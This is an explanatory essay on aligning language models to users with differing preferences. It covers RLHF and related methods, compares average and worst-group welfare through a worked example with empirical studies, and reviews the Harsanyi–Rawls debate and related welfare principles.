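# Average welfare and worst-group welfare in aligning AI models to people who disagree

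## How a model is trained on people who disagree

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then adjust it so that its responses suit the people who will use it. In part of this second stage, people compare responses, and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

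The people who compare a model's responses disagree with one another, and so do the people who later use the model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users would want an answer that speaks to their faith, and others would want a secular one. A developer who trains one model for both needs some idea of what it means to serve them well. It could mean the highest average welfare across everyone, the highest welfare for whichever group the model serves worst, or a separate promise to each group. All of these aims rely on the same data, a large set of comparisons.

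### Collecting comparisons

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own responses, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine contains 36.

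Labelers compare answers because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On some interfaces, labelers also rate how strong their preference is. In Anthropic's early work, labelers used an eight-point scale running from one response to the other, but the researchers discarded the strength of each preference before training and kept only the choice. Lambert adds that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. AI systems also supply some of the judgments, in a proportion that outsiders do not know.

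People comparing responses can only choose among the ones they are shown, so the resulting dataset can't record that some of them would have preferred an answer that was never offered. Zhang and colleagues sampled responses to everyday prompts from 21 models, four at a time, and looked for answers that leaned towards religious and traditional values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained one. When the researchers asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

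### From comparisons to a reward

The usual link between what people want and what they choose is the Bradley–Terry model. Give each response a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for a particular user. The learner never sees this number. The model assumes that

chance of choosing a over b = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. β is the comparison sharpness, which measures how reliably a user's choices follow the user's utilities.

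If a user's utilities are 0.9 for response a and 0.4 for response b, the difference is 0.5. With β = 1, the user chooses a with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. With β = 4, the probability is σ(2), or about 88%. The user looks nearly undecided in the first case and quite decided in the second, even though their tastes are the same. Utilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same percentages, because only the difference enters the formula.

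The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by replacing its final layer. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under a Bradley–Terry model, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. (All logarithms here are natural.) If there are only two responses, a and b, and people chose a 70% of the time, the best fit is a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, since σ(0.85) is about 0.7. The data determine only the gap, because adding 10 to both rewards would change no prediction.

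At this step, the reward model treats everyone's choices as if they came from one set of utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with that user's own utilities.

### Tuning the model near a reference

Developers then tune the language model to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty discourages it from drifting away from a reference model, normally the one that existed before this step. Write π for the tuned model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference's. The objective is

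average reward under π − η × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over responses of π × log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. The weight η sets how much drift costs.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the tuned model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The solution π is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/η), so when η is small, a modest lead in the comparisons can become near-certainty in the output. Suppose the reference model gives a and b equal probability and a's reward is higher by the 0.85 from above. The tuned model then gives a with probability 70% when η = 1, 84% when η = 0.5, and above 99.9% when η = 0.1.

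Theorists often replace the penalty with a hard cap, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ, where τ is the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent. A limit of 0 allows only the reference policy. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over m responses, a limit of log m allows any policy over those responses.

Two other procedures start from the same comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues introduced one of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), which inverts the solution above. Any policy is optimal for some reward, and that reward equals η × log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry fit, so it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

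Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces rewards with predicted preferences between pairs of responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. They then look for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy.

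### Lotteries, policies and groups

The terms here follow *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which fixes one prompt and a list of candidate responses. A lottery is a probability distribution over those responses that is the same for every user, such as "70% a, 30% b". A policy, such as a trained language model, is a rule that gives the probability of each response and can depend on information the system has about the user. A lottery is a policy that does not use this information.

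Systems with user accounts often have a good deal of information about each user, from custom instructions, settings and a memory of earlier conversations. This allows a group-conditioned policy, which can give different lotteries to users in different groups. The KL limit applies to each lottery separately.

Brodkey and colleagues require someone to list the groups before training starts. Group k has a share p_k, the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Groups may overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 1. For example, a person can be over 55 and also live in Brazil.

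### What pooling does

Pooled training means fitting one reward model or one policy to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. Its effect is easiest to see with two groups that do not overlap. Let 70% of users have the utilities from before, 0.9 for a and 0.4 for b, and let the other 30% have them the other way round. With β = 4, members of the larger group choose a 88% of the time and members of the smaller group 12% of the time. A user drawn at random therefore chooses a with probability

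0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.65.

The pooled comparison rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a whole table of comparisons. The pooled table is α times the English speakers' table plus (1 − α) times the Spanish speakers' table, where α is the English speakers' share.

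A reward model fitted to the 65% has a reward gap of about 0.63, which at β = 4 is the gap for a user whose two utilities differ by 0.16. No such user exists in this population, because everyone's utilities differ by 0.5 in one direction or the other. Gölz and colleagues call the user that the reward model describes "mythical". If the KL limit is loose, tuning for that user gives everybody response a, which is the worse response for 30% of them. Pooled training can also lower average welfare, for reasons that need a separate argument.

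The weights in this calculation are each group's share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of the users. If the smaller group supplied only 10% of the comparisons, the pooled rate would be 80%, even though nobody's tastes had changed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves. More than 96% of their data was in English.

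The formula also requires each person to belong to exactly one group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against applying it to overlapping groups, where it would count some people twice. They also show that a model can match the pooled figure while getting each group wrong. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates still reproduces the pooled 50%.

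With more than two responses, the choice of procedure starts to matter. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe both RLHF and DPO as hidden voting rules close to the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it wins across all its pairings. NLHF can reach a different result from the same votes. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses and three types of people, each type certain about one pair and indifferent about the others:

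| Type | Share | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | second response over first |
| 2 | 35% | first response over third |
| 3 | 35% | third response over second |

The shares here are one instance of their general formula. Pooling the votes gives a cycle in which the second response beats the first with 65% of the vote, while the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each with 67.5%. The first response has the best average win rate, at 51.25%, so RLHF with no KL limit would always produce it. NLHF gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. Munos and colleagues think this fits a divided population better, but every user still gets the same probabilities.

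### How much people differ

Raw disagreement between labelers is weak evidence that their tastes differ. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but two people with identical utilities would agree about as often if each picked the better response 84% of the time. Larger studies that record who made each choice are more informative.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for Zhang and colleagues, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance one traditional, one secular and one balanced. In every country most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers scored clearly away from it in each direction. The 21 models, answering in English, clustered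 in one corner, and their scores matched only 41% of the human ones. Because the researchers selected responses to bring out differences in values, the study shows that these differences exist but not how often they come up in ordinary use.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. Their 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain talked with two unnamed models at once, about whatever they liked, and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. The age differences may partly reflect what younger and older people chose to talk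 about, but for a developer that is still a difference in what they need.

People share some preferences. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared original responses with versions rewritten to reduce risks, and participants generally preferred the rewritten ones. Those whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer them, but the study found no statistically significant evidence that location, language or experience changed the overall preference.

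## When average welfare and worst-group welfare conflict

A response that suits most users can suit a smaller group badly. A developer who maximises average welfare will often choose that response anyway, while one who maximises worst-group welfare will look for a response that leaves the worst-off group better off. How far these choices differ depends on the available responses, the sizes of the groups, and whether the model can tell the groups apart.

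### The two measures

Take one user and one prompt. A policy gives this user each response a with probability π(a), and the response has utility u(a) for them, so their expected utility is the sum of π(a) × u(a) over all responses. Average welfare, W, is the mean of this number over the whole population. The welfare of group k, written W_k, is the mean over that group's members, and worst-group welfare is the lowest W_k. When every user belongs to exactly one group,

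W = p_1 W_1 + p_2 W_2 + … + p_K W_K,

where p_k is the group share. Average welfare therefore can't fall below worst-group welfare, and the two are equal only when all groups fare equally well. A small group has little effect on the average: if a group with a 5% share loses 0.6, the average falls by 0.03. Worst-group welfare is also a mean, taken within a group, so it can be high while some members of that group do badly.

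### The running example

Suppose again that users tell a chatbot about a loss, and that an 80% majority wants a secular answer while a 20% minority wants a religious one. Response A is secular and has utility 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. Response B is religious and has utility 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Response C is a compromise, with utility 0.7 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority.

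| Lottery | Majority | Minority | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Always C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 10/11 C, 1/11 B | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Always serving A gives the highest average, but always serving C does far better for the worst-served group. Always serving C is still not quite the maximin choice, because the minority gets less than the majority, and serving B some of the time narrows that gap. If C is served with probability c and B otherwise, the majority's expected welfare is 0.7c and the minority's is 0.6c + (1 − c). The two are equal at c = 10/11, where each group gets 7/11, or about 0.636. Serving B more often than that would make the majority the worst-served group. Even at c = 10/11, a member of the majority gets a response worth nothing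 to them one time in eleven.

The calculation assumes that a utility of 0.6 means the same for everyone. If the minority's utilities were all half as large, maximin would give B a probability of 4/9 instead of 1/11. Some settings have a natural common unit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the example of kidney transplants, where planners count years of life adjusted for their quality. Chatbot responses have no such unit, so the numbers here are assumptions.

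### What the worst-served group's gain costs

The useful lotteries are those that no other lottery beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. They form a frontier that runs from always choosing A, through mixtures of A and C, to always choosing C, and then through mixtures of C and B to the maximin lottery.

Between A and C, raising the minority's welfare by 0.1 lowers the majority's by 0.05, so the average changes by 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02. Once worst-group welfare passes 0.60, at C, the same gain lowers the majority's welfare by 0.175, and the average changes by 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.175 = −0.12. The average therefore falls six times as much for the same gain, and only 0.036 is left to gain. Stopping at C gives the worst-served group 94% of the possible improvement, with 73% of the total loss in average welfare.

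The price of fairness, as economists call it, is the relative loss in total utility from choosing a fair solution. In the running example, it is 15% for always C and about 20% for the maximin lottery. Cao and colleagues prove that in the worst case it approaches 100% as the number of people grows, if some people can gain far more than others. Their version of maximin compares each person's utility with the most that person could get, which makes no difference in the running example because everyone's maximum is 1.

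In the first stretch, raising the minority's welfare lowers the average only slightly because C is a good compromise. Without C, the developer could only mix A and B, and each 0.1 gain for the minority would lower the average by 0.06. Maximin would then choose A or B with equal probability, giving both groups 0.5 and leaving the average 37.5% below its maximum. The tradeoff therefore depends on which responses the model produces, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling seldom produces the answers some users want.

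The conflict is also greater when the minority is smaller. If its share were 10%, each 0.1 step from A toward C would lower the average by 0.035 instead of 0.02. At a share of one third, A and C would have the same average, and above that C's would be higher.

A developer could also give the minority more weight than its share. A has the highest weighted average when that weight is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 7/11, and B when it is above 7/11. At exactly 7/11, B, C and every mixture of them tie, including the maximin lottery, so no weight makes that lottery the only best choice. Other rules, such as the isoelastic family of welfare functions, can favour a mixture over any single option.

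Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend this picture from one prompt to all prompts. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, so one vector can summarise a model's effects, and each person's welfare is a linear function of that vector. The vectors that some model can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also in the set. Maximising a weighted average of welfare over this set is a linear problem, and it always has a solution at a corner. Maximin is a special case of limiting the harm to any person, and its solution can lie between corners, as it does in the running example. Because the vector covers all prompts, a model could make up for a group's loss on one question with a gain on another.

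### The PRISM welfare experiment

A similar conflict appeared when researchers asked which existing model different groups would choose for everyone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held with 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

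The researchers wanted to know how the choice of raters affects everyone else's welfare. Ideally they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback, but that was beyond the study's scope, so they drew a panel of participants at random and found the model the panel rated highest on average. They then calculated how well other people would fare if that were the only model.

The researchers drew seven kinds of panel from the United States sample. Four were drawn from the whole sample, which roughly matched the census, and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. The other three had 100 members who were all male, all white, or all aged 45 or over. For each kind of panel, the researchers measured the welfare of the whole sample, of people who were not male, of people who were not white, and of people under 45. They measured welfare by the mean rating that people gave the chosen model and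 by how often people picked that model when it was one of the options.

Small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a model with low average welfare. Panels drawn from one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. All-male panels did worse for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels produced higher average welfare in the whole sample than representative panels did, but left people who were not white worse off.

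The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a representative panel of ten users, drawn at random, picks the response with the highest mean utility for the panel. About 12% of panels will include at least four members of the minority, and these will almost always pick C. The rest will pick A. Over many panels, average welfare is about 0.785 and the minority's welfare is about 0.07. A panel drawn only from the majority always picks A, which raises average welfare to 0.80 and lowers the minority's to zero. The representative panel produces lower average welfare because it sometimes over-represents the minority by chance, and the minority benefits only in those cases. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether their result arose this way.

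Repeating the analysis with the British sample gave a similar pattern, as did using the measure based on choices, which does not require people to use the slider in the same way. But the samples were small, so some of the differences could be noise. People also chose their own topics, so a panel might have favoured a model because it was good at the topics its members chose, and not because they had different tastes in answers.

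*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the ideal experiment. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany all rated responses from one pool, on prompts related to gender, so topics did not differ systematically between groups. The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups and repeated this with seven base models. Feedback from liberals led to emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than feedback from conservatives, and feedback from white participants led to scores 0.046 higher than feedback from Black participants. Women's feedback led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's. These effects are small but consistent. Another AI model assigned the scores, so they measure differences in the models' behavior, not how much better or worse off each group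 would be.

In PRISM, Americans who saw the most popular model beside three others picked it only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone in a population.

### When the model can tell the groups apart

So far, everyone has received the same lottery. If each user's group is known, the model can instead serve A to the majority and B to the minority. Both groups then have a welfare of 1, so average and worst-group welfare are both 1. Brodkey and colleagues give a similar example with two equally large groups that want opposite responses. In that example, every shared lottery has an average welfare of 0.5, and a policy that depends on the user's group reaches 1.

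When the groups share a lottery, their interests conflict because any probability given to B is unavailable for A. Separate lotteries remove this conflict, because the developer can choose the best one for each group without affecting the other. The resulting policy maximises the average, the minimum, and any other measure that rises with each group's welfare.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes this case for language models in general. It describes personalisation as a "genuine Pareto improvement", a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. The claim is correct in the running example, where the minority goes from 0 to 1 and the majority keeps A, but it relies on conditions that often fail.

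Sometimes different groups have to share one output. For example, two groups of patients can't each have their own ranking of who should receive the same kidney. Cao and colleagues report that 43,617 people joined the American kidney waiting list in 2021, while surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A policy that maximises the total years of healthy life gained could disadvantage patients who would gain fewer years. Knowing who those patients are does not remove the conflict, because all patients still share one ranking.

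In other cases the model could give different answers but does not know who is asking. Suppose it guesses each user's group correctly 70% of the time, whichever group they belong to. If it serves A when it guesses "majority" and B when it guesses "minority", both groups get 0.70, the highest worst-group welfare possible with this information. Serving C instead of B to users it guesses are in the minority gives the highest average, 0.812, but the actual minority then gets only 0.42. More accurate guesses raise both the highest possible worst-group welfare and the highest possible average. Once more than 87.5% of guesses are correct, serving A to the apparent majority and B to the apparent minority maximizes both.

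Overlapping groups cause a related problem. The best lottery for people over 55 may differ from the best one for people in Brazil, but a 60-year-old in Brazil can receive only one lottery.

A tight KL limit can leave a minority with low welfare even when the model knows which group each user belongs to. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%, and the limit is 0.5. Always serving A, the majority's favourite, requires a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which is within the limit. Always serving B, the minority's favourite, would require log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The best permitted lottery for the minority is roughly 53% A, 34% C and 13% B, which gives it a welfare of 0.33. The limit here applies to each lottery separately, so neither group's lottery restricts the other's. If the limit applied to the average divergence across all users, the groups would compete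 for it.

When everyone is served the same lottery, a looser limit can make some groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues tested several training methods on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. One method, NLHF, served everyone the same lottery. Loosening its limit let the lottery move further towards the coffees that most people liked. Welfare rose in the population as a whole but fell among women, people aged 45 and over, and people who rated their own coffee expertise as low.

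The conflict can return earlier, when a developer with scarce data decides whose preferences to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI model's guesses for the rest. They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the resulting data represent that person's preferences. A developer who maximises the mean score uses each label where it corrects the largest error, and those errors may all be in one group. They prove that the other group's score can then be arbitrarily low, even if the budget could have covered that group completely and still met a minimum set for the first. They also prove that if some allocation meets every group's minimum, the right group weights would lead to one.

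Optimizing directly for the worst-served group still requires data from that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that an existing maximin training method performs much worse when some groups supply far fewer comparisons than others. It proposes learning the traits that groups share from all groups' combined data.

The gains from personalisation have so far been modest. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' pooled preferences. The third had also learned a separate representation of each participant from their own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.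 People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individually personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one.

There are several possible reasons. Participants had completed only about five conversations each in the original study, so there was little to learn from, and their tastes may have changed since. The researchers also point out that even a pooled model can adapt to different users, because a prompt can reveal what kind of answer its author wants. A small average gain does not rule out a large gain for a few people. In the running example, telling the groups apart raises the average from 0.80 to 1 and the minority's welfare from 0 to 1. If the minority were 2% of users, its gain would be the same, but the average would rise by only 0.02.

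## The moral case for the average, the worst-off and positions between

Whether a developer should serve A, C or the maximin lottery in the running example is a moral question. The best-known dispute about it is between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who argued about how to organise a whole society. Both ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, and they reach opposite answers.

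### Harsanyi's argument for the average

A wealthy capitalist may prefer capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, calls this a personal preference. It would become a moral judgement if the man chose without knowing what his own position would be. The argument has four premises:

1. A moral judgement about a policy is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society.
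2. When the chooser imagines being someone else, they take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
3. The utilities of different people can go on one scale.
4. A rational person facing uncertainty maximises expected utility.

With n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each one, so the expected utility of a policy is its average welfare, (u_1 + … + u_n)/n. In the running example, the chooser has an 80% chance of belonging to the majority and therefore chooses A, which has the highest average.

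Rawls (1999) works through the same derivation in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, but rejects its use of probabilities. He argues that someone who knows nothing about their society or their place in it has no evidence about how likely each place is, and so no basis for calculating expected utility. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose a person must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first implies that they put the candidate's chance of winning at half or more, and choosing the second implies half or less. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were certain, or nearly so.

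In the running example the implied probability is lower, because maximin selects a mixture of responses. The maximin lottery is a best choice only for someone who puts their chance of belonging to the minority at 7/11, or about 64%. This still greatly exaggerates the minority's actual share of users, which is 20%. Harsanyi adds that the equal chances can express the principle that everyone's interests have the same weight, without representing a belief.

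Rawls also objects to the way Harsanyi measures utility. Economists usually infer it from the risks people will take. If someone is indifferent between getting an outcome for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of their best outcome and a 40% chance of their worst, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.6. Rawls thinks such numbers reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that people take risks for things that matter to them. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, for example, must want the $1,000 very badly. This shows that the measure captures how much people care about an outcome, but two people who care equally would still get different utilities if one were more cautious.

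### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi also had an argument that does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved a theorem from three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries follow them too.
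3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Social welfare must therefore equal a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_n u_n, plus a constant, where the a's are fixed weights.

By the third premise, social welfare depends only on people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities under the two policies. The second premise requires social welfare to be halfway between its two values as well. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, always behaves this way.

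Maximin does not work this way. In the running example, A and B each have a worst-group welfare of 0, so a coin toss between them should also score 0. But the toss gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, so its maximin score is 0.5. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise on similar grounds in 1967, arguing that a society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to favouring one person, because the toss gives both a chance. A defender of the premise can answer that somebody still gets nothing once the coin has landed.

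The theorem does not fix how much weight each person's utility gets. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that some people could count for more than others, and that Harsanyi relied on the equal-chance argument to rule this out. Alignment researchers sometimes cite the theorem as the reason for pursuing average welfare, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) do in *The Sign Estimator*. The theorem supports adding utilities together, but counting everyone equally needs a separate argument.

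### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

Maximising the average can require some people to accept worse lives so that others gain more. Rawls thinks justice rules this out, because each person has "an inviolability founded on justice". He imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, their abilities or even what they value. His reasoning runs as follows:

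1. Nobody behind the veil can secure special advantages, and nobody has a reason to accept special disadvantages, so they begin with an equal division.
2. They do not envy one another, so they have no reason to refuse inequalities that make everyone better off than equality would.
3. Because they start from equality, those who gain least from an inequality can veto it.
4. They therefore allow only inequalities that they can justify to those who gain least.

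The result is the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The steps above establish only that everyone must do better than under equality, not that the worst-off must do as well as they can.

Rawls closes some of the gap by comparing his principle with the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty. He argues that this rule, which he doesn't recommend in general, is reasonable when the chooser can't know how likely each outcome is, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He thinks the choice behind the veil meets these conditions because people's liberties and life prospects depend on it.

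Rawls later put less weight on the comparison. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and defends the standard without relying on the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that he came to see that the rule can't justify the difference principle over a rival that already protects basic liberties and guarantees a decent minimum, because nobody's position under that rival would be intolerable. His main argument became one of reciprocity, that under the difference principle the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off.

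Using Rawls's principles to choose chatbot responses extends his theory. He wrote them for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions, and warned that they "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations". The difference principle applies to income, wealth and positions of power, not utility. Rawls defines the least advantaged as the people in the lowest income class, but the group that a chatbot serves worst might have high incomes.

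The running example also lacks most of the conditions that make maximin reasonable. The developer can estimate that the minority makes up 20% of users, and a secular answer may disappoint a grieving believer without being intolerable. The case for maximin would be stronger for a system that helped decide who got medical treatment or a job, or for responses that could endanger some users. The reciprocity argument may apply more easily, since the minority has a reasonable complaint if the majority's gains always make the minority worse off.

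### A large loss for a small gain

Harsanyi thinks following maximin would lead both individuals and societies to absurd choices. A person in New York who is offered an excellent job in Chicago would have to refuse it because the plane might crash on the way, however small the chance. Or suppose two patients have pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer and only a few months to live even if treated, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Under the difference principle, the drug should go to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, though it would do the other patient far more good. More generally, Harsanyi argues, maximin puts the slightest interest of the worst-off person ahead of the most important interests of everyone else.

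Rawls had considered a similar objection in his book. He grants that it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. But he thinks such choices can't arise in practice, because his principles also require equal liberties and fair opportunity, and large inequalities tend to shrink in a competitive economy with these protections. In 1974 he added that maximin applies to large institutions and not to how a doctor treats patients.

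Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept". He pointed out that the same problem arises when a country decides whether its health system should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply. But Rawls distinguishes situations by the kind of institution involved, not by the number of people. He also leaves medical care largely to other principles, such as fair equality of opportunity, so the health example does not clearly count against the difference principle.

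A developer who borrows maximin without these other principles can easily face the choices that Rawls excluded. Suppose response D gives the majority a utility of 0.95 and the minority 0.30, while response E gives the majority 0.35 and the minority 0.31. Maximin selects E. The majority loses 0.60 so that the minority can gain 0.01, and average welfare falls from 0.82 to 0.34.

Average welfare has the opposite problem. If a minority were 2% of users, a developer maximising the average would lower the minority's welfare from 0.60 to 0 to raise everyone else's by 0.013.

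### Priority, sufficiency and leximin

Prioritarianism, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, falls between these extremes. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. Prioritarians don't value equality in itself, so they see no reason to make better-off people worse off when nobody gains.

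A prioritarian can express this by adding up the square roots of people's utilities instead of the utilities themselves. A rise from 0 to 0.1 then counts about six times as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1. Response D scores 0.89 on this measure and E scores 0.58, so a prioritarian using it would not impose a large loss on the majority to give the minority a gain of 0.01.

Prioritarians have to reject at least one of the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose every user prefers an even chance of utility 1 or 0 to a response that gives 0.4 for certain. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each outcome's utility before averaging scores the gamble 0.50 and the certain response 0.63, and so overrules a preference everyone shares. Taking square roots of expected utilities instead avoids this, but society's preferences then fail the coin-toss test, as they do under maximin.

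Harry Frankfurt argued instead, in his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, that everyone should have enough, and that once they do, it does not matter that some have more. If "enough" means 0.5 in the running example, the developer could serve A one time in six and C otherwise. The majority would get 0.75 and the minority 0.50, for an average of 0.70, which is the highest average possible when everyone gets at least 0.5.

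The difficulty is deciding how much is enough. If the threshold is 0.65, no lottery gives both groups enough, and a developer who maximised the number of people with enough would serve only the majority. Rawls discusses a related view, which maximises the average once everyone has a decent minimum, and concedes that it is much harder to argue against than maximising the average alone. He objects that people will keep disagreeing about how high the minimum should be, and that above it the worst-off may still lose so that others can gain. A developer can build such a minimum into training as a constraint.

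Leximin breaks ties in maximin. It compares the worst-off first and, if they are equally well off, the second worst-off, and so on. For example, always serving C gives the majority 0.70 and the minority 0.60, while another lottery gives both groups 0.60. Maximin ranks the two equally, but leximin ranks always serving C higher because the majority is better off. In the full running example, leximin and maximin choose the same lottery, because only one lottery has the highest minimum.

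In the 1970s, economists including Peter Hammond showed that leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies three axioms:

- **Anonymity:** exchanging two people's welfare levels makes no difference.
- **Strong Pareto:** a change is an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- **Hammond equity:** if a better-off person loses, a worse-off person gains, and the loser still has at least as much as the gainer, the change does not make things worse. The sizes of the gain and the loss do not matter.

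Hammond equity is the controversial axiom. In D, four people have 0.95 each and a fifth has 0.30. If one of the four drops to 0.35 and the fifth person gains 0.0025, Hammond equity implies that the result is no worse. Three more such changes lead to E, where the four have 0.35 each and the fifth has 0.31. Anyone who finds the move from D to E unacceptable has to reject the axiom.

### The isoelastic family

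A single formula connects the average to maximin. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used it in an early experiment with language models. Applied to groups, it scores a lottery by

V = (p_1 W_1^(1−α) + … + p_K W_K^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

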